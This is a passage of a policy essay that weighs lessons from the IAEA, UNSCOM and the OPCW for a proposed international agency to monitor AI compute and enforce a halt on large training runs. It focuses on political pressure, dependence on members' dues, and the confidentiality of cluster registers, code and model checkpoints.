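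South Africa had sat on the Board since 1957 as the African state most advanced in nuclear technology. In 1976 the General Conference asked the Board to review South Africa's seat because of apartheid, and in June 1977 the Board gave the seat to Egypt. The moral case for the change was strong, but the Statute's test for the seat was technical, and South Africa still had the more advanced programme. It was developing uranium enrichment at a plant closed to inspectors, and it later built six nuclear weapons. Losing the seat probably made little difference to that secrecy, which had begun earlier.

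The dispute over Israel did more damage. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Arab governments and their supporters tried to suspend Israel's membership rights. In September 1982 they failed to win the necessary two-thirds majority in the General Conference. They then challenged the Israeli delegation's credentials, a step that needed only a simple majority, and won by 41 to 39. The American delegation walked out, followed by Britain's and several others. The United States stopped taking part in the agency's work and withheld its dues until early 1983, returning after the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

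A narrow majority had used a procedural vote on credentials to get part of what it could not get openly, and the largest contributor had limited the effect by withholding money and staying away. A halt agency's founding treaty could prevent this use of credentials votes by confining them to whether a delegation's papers are genuine, but it could hardly stop a large contributor from using the same tactics.

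None of these votes changed an inspector's finding. Autonomy protects the staff's technical work better than it protects the bodies where governments vote. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the IAEA's legitimacy as adequate because states consent to inspections, but weaker once the results enter a political process that great powers dominate.

The staff are not entirely sheltered either. In November 2026 the agency was preparing to appoint a Russian official to a senior post despite Ukraine's protests, according to Agerpres' *AIEA se pregătește să numească un responsabil rus într-o funcție de conducere* (2026). Grossi, the Director General, is running for UN Secretary-General, which requires the Security Council's backing. He came second in a recent Council straw poll, with nine votes of encouragement and four of discouragement, according to Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is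 eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026).

Iran already accuses Grossi, the Director General, of taking sides. Because of his candidacy for UN office, it can now point out that the governments judging its case also decide whether he gets his next job, even if the candidacy has not influenced anything he has written about Iran. A halt agency could avoid this problem by barring its head from seeking UN office until some years after leaving.

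### Dependence on members' dues

The IAEA decides its own budget but cannot make its members pay on time. In June 2026 it had enough money to operate only until mid-August, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). More than half the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid their share for that year.

The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the regular budget, roughly $250 million a year, and both have increasingly paid late, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), which calls the delays "bullying behaviour". The delays may have more ordinary causes, but they still give the two governments influence. The only penalty for late payment is the loss of voting rights once a member is about two years behind, so a large contributor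 can cause a cash crisis long before then.

Since the 1980s the main Western contributors have also pressed UN bodies to hold their budgets flat, first in real terms and later in nominal terms, which means that inflation cuts them every year. The IAEA covered part of the shortfall with voluntary payments, which donors can direct to the programmes they prefer. In a halt agency, a donor might pay generously for inspections of its rivals and leave inspections at home understaffed.

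A closer tie to the UN would not solve this. The same two countries account for 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget (GZERO Media, *The UN's "major donor syndrome"*, 2026). The United States owed the UN about $5 billion in August 2026 and planned to pay $850 million of it (ABC News, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*, 2026). The OPCW, which is also autonomous, lacks a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of missing American payments. It may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026).

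The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would base contributions on the UN's scale, with a floor and a ceiling. A low ceiling would make the agency less dependent on its two most important members, though others would pay more. The agency could also charge the owners of large chip clusters for monitoring and keep a year's costs in reserve.

### The Security Council's own inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had far more power than the IAEA has under its Statute. The Security Council created UNSCOM as a subsidiary organ through resolution 687 of April 1991, which set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire. UNSCOM was to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and oversee their destruction. It also helped the IAEA's Director General with the nuclear inspections.

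UNSCOM could inspect sites that Iraq had not declared, and in August 1991 the Council demanded immediate and unrestricted access for its inspectors. They used helicopters and an American U-2 spy plane. Iraq often obstructed them, but sanctions and the threat of force backed their demands. They supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive biological weapons programme that it had denied for four years.

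UNSCOM depended on governments for much of its staff, equipment and intelligence. Governments lent it many of its inspectors and kept paying their salaries. In early 1999 American newspapers, citing US officials, reported that American intelligence had used the inspections as cover to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. The reports gave Iraq evidence for its long-standing accusation that the inspectors were spies. UNSCOM had already left Iraq shortly before the American and British air strikes of December 1998, and it never went back.

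The Council replaced it a year later with a new commission, whose inspectors had to be UN employees. Hans Blix, who had by then retired from the IAEA, became its head. The new commission had the same legal form as the old one, a subsidiary organ of the Council, but the reform changed who employed the inspectors. Its funds came from Iraq's supervised oil sales, so it depended less on members' dues than the IAEA does.

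UNSCOM drew its power from the Security Council and Iraq's defeat, but it lost its independence largely because it relied on borrowed staff and equipment. The IAEA's team in Iraq had similar rights of access under the same resolutions, so an agency does not have to belong to the Council to use such power. Even a formally autonomous agency may lack independence if governments supply its inspectors.

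The US-China coalition would be closer to UNSCOM in this respect, since its main inspectors would work for the US and Chinese governments. Both governments could accept this because each would gain as much access as the other, but other members would get no comparable access in return.

### What a halt agency would know

The draft treaty would give an agency more commercially and militarily useful information than nuclear inspectors usually hold.

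| Information | When the agency would receive it | How someone could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip clusters, with locations, serial numbers and network links | Within 120 days, then at least every 90 days | Choosing targets for sabotage or air strikes |
| Planned chip transfers | At least 14 days ahead | Stealing or intercepting chips |
| Training code | Before any run of 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Copying methods that get more from fewer chips |
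| Checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model | On request | Running the model or training it further |
| Names of whistleblowers | When they come forward | Punishing them or their families |

The agency would inspect training data under supervision, with safeguards against copying, but the draft requires developers to hand over their code. If that code were stolen from the agency, the theft could harm the company that wrote it. It would also weaken the halt if the code let others train capable systems with less computation.

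Most of the checkpoints would come from fairly small models, because the draft limits new training runs. But it permits up to 10^23 operations of further training on models that existed before the treaty. A company that used more than 10^22 operations to adjust one of today's strongest models would have to report the run and, on request, give the agency a copy of the adjusted model, which would be worth stealing.

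If the agency found a violation in a declared run, it would give every member enough information to judge the case. The Director-General could also release detailed information from model reviews, even to the public, if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The exception is understandable, but it lets one official judge when to reveal a company's secrets.

### If the Security Council asks for the data

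If a halt agency signed the 1957 agreement unchanged, the Security Council could use Article IX to demand the agency's secrets despite the protection in Article II. No government could do this alone, because the Council would have to agree on the request, and a permanent member could probably veto a request for its own companies' data.

Companies in Japan, South Korea or Canada would lack that protection. If the Council asked for their code, it would go to 15 governments, including those of the United States and China, and nothing in the agreement would stop those governments from passing it to their own laboratories. A rival could even have a legitimate reason to ask, because the code might be the best evidence in a dispute over whether a training run broke the limit.

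Governments that expected this would tell the agency less from the start. They would dispute requests for code and classify more of their data centres as military, so a clause meant to inform the Council could leave the agency with less to report.

### Iran's complaint about the Board

Secrets can also leak without any request from the Council. In June 2025 Iranian officials and state media accused the IAEA of passing confidential information to Israel, including the names of scientists who were later assassinated. They also said that Grossi's critical report of 31 May had prepared the way for Israel's attack. Grossi stood by the report and denied that it had provided a pretext for military action. Iran has not publicly proved that the agency leaked the names. Also in June 2025, Grossi told reporters that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents some years earlier.

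Iran's law suspending cooperation, which took effect in July 2025, made further inspections depend on approval from its Supreme National Security Council. That November, the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the attacks had not hit. Access narrowed again after the second war. Inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

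Iran told IAEA members that month that inspection data could reach the United States, a Board member, and help it plan attacks. The US military had just offered up to $20 million for information on the "facilities, equipment, and associated personnel" of Iran's nuclear programme, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Slams US's 'Repugnant' $20Mn Reward for Nuclear Info* (2026) reports. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote to the UN and the IAEA that the reward endangered nuclear staff and could erode confidence in safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Iran Asks U.N. and IAEA to Condemn U.S. Nuclear Reward Offer* (2026).

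Iran has obvious reasons of its own to keep inspectors away from its enriched uranium. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied with Grossi's assessment that no technical obstacle prevented a return to the damaged sites, but that does not answer Iran's point about confidentiality. The United States has bombed Iranian facilities and also receives the agency's reports on them. After the 2025 attacks, Grossi (2025) said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that those reports contained "substantial details" about the strikes. Satellites could show much of the damage, but an attacker would still find an expert assessment useful.

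This problem would be worse for a halt agency, because the draft treaty lets members destroy data centres as a last resort. A country that registered its clusters would give their locations to an agency partly run by the governments most able to bomb them. The draft should explicitly restrict access to the register to the inspectors, which it does not currently do.

### Telling the Security Council less

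One remedy is to narrow the duty to inform the Council. The agency could report every breach but supply only the supporting information its founding treaty allows, as the OPCW does. The Council would then find it harder to check an accusation, and the accused government could say that the agency was hiding weak evidence. Such disputes arise even when the IAEA reports in detail. In June 2026 Russia, China and Iran called a report by the Director General on Iran legally invalid, Ulyanov told the Board (*Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation to the International Organizations*, 2026).

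The agency could instead send its findings and a description of its methods, and keep the underlying data. This would protect code and models well, but the Council would have to take the agency's word for the facts. Access to the originals mattered in the Iraq inspections. The United States gave the IAEA documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger, and in March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei told the Council that they were not authentic. A summary would probably not have exposed the forgery.

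Outside experts admitted to a secure site could restore some of that check. But governments would have to agree on whom to send, which could take weeks, and each Council member would be relying on experts it had not chosen on its own.

Inspectors could also use methods that reveal less. Fischer records that by the 1990s governments accepted that the IAEA might verify nuclear material from dismantled weapons. From 1996 to 2002, the agency worked with the United States and Russia on ways to verify it without exposing weapon designs. An instrument would measure the material behind a barrier and show the inspector only whether the material had passed. The three never put the system into use.

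Some methods in the draft treaty could work similarly. Meters on a data centre's power and network traffic show how hard its chips are working without copying what they compute. Limits on the connections between chips can make large-scale training impractical while letting people use existing models. The agency could also rerun a sample of the declared work at its own facility. That requires the code, but the agency could use a sealed computer that reports only whether the result matched the declaration and then erases everything.

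The Council would learn from a mismatch that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was a banned training run, a secret military project or a faulty meter. To find out, it would need the data that the method was designed to protect. The government would also have to trust that the sealed computer contained no hidden way to copy its code, and the agency would have to trust that the government had not tampered with the computer.

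The draft treaty requires operators to switch off chips the agency cannot verify, which partly avoids this problem. A government could choose between showing inspectors more and shutting the chips down, and the Council would not have to judge what the chips had been doing. If the government refused both, the Council would have clear evidence of the refusal but might still know little about the danger.
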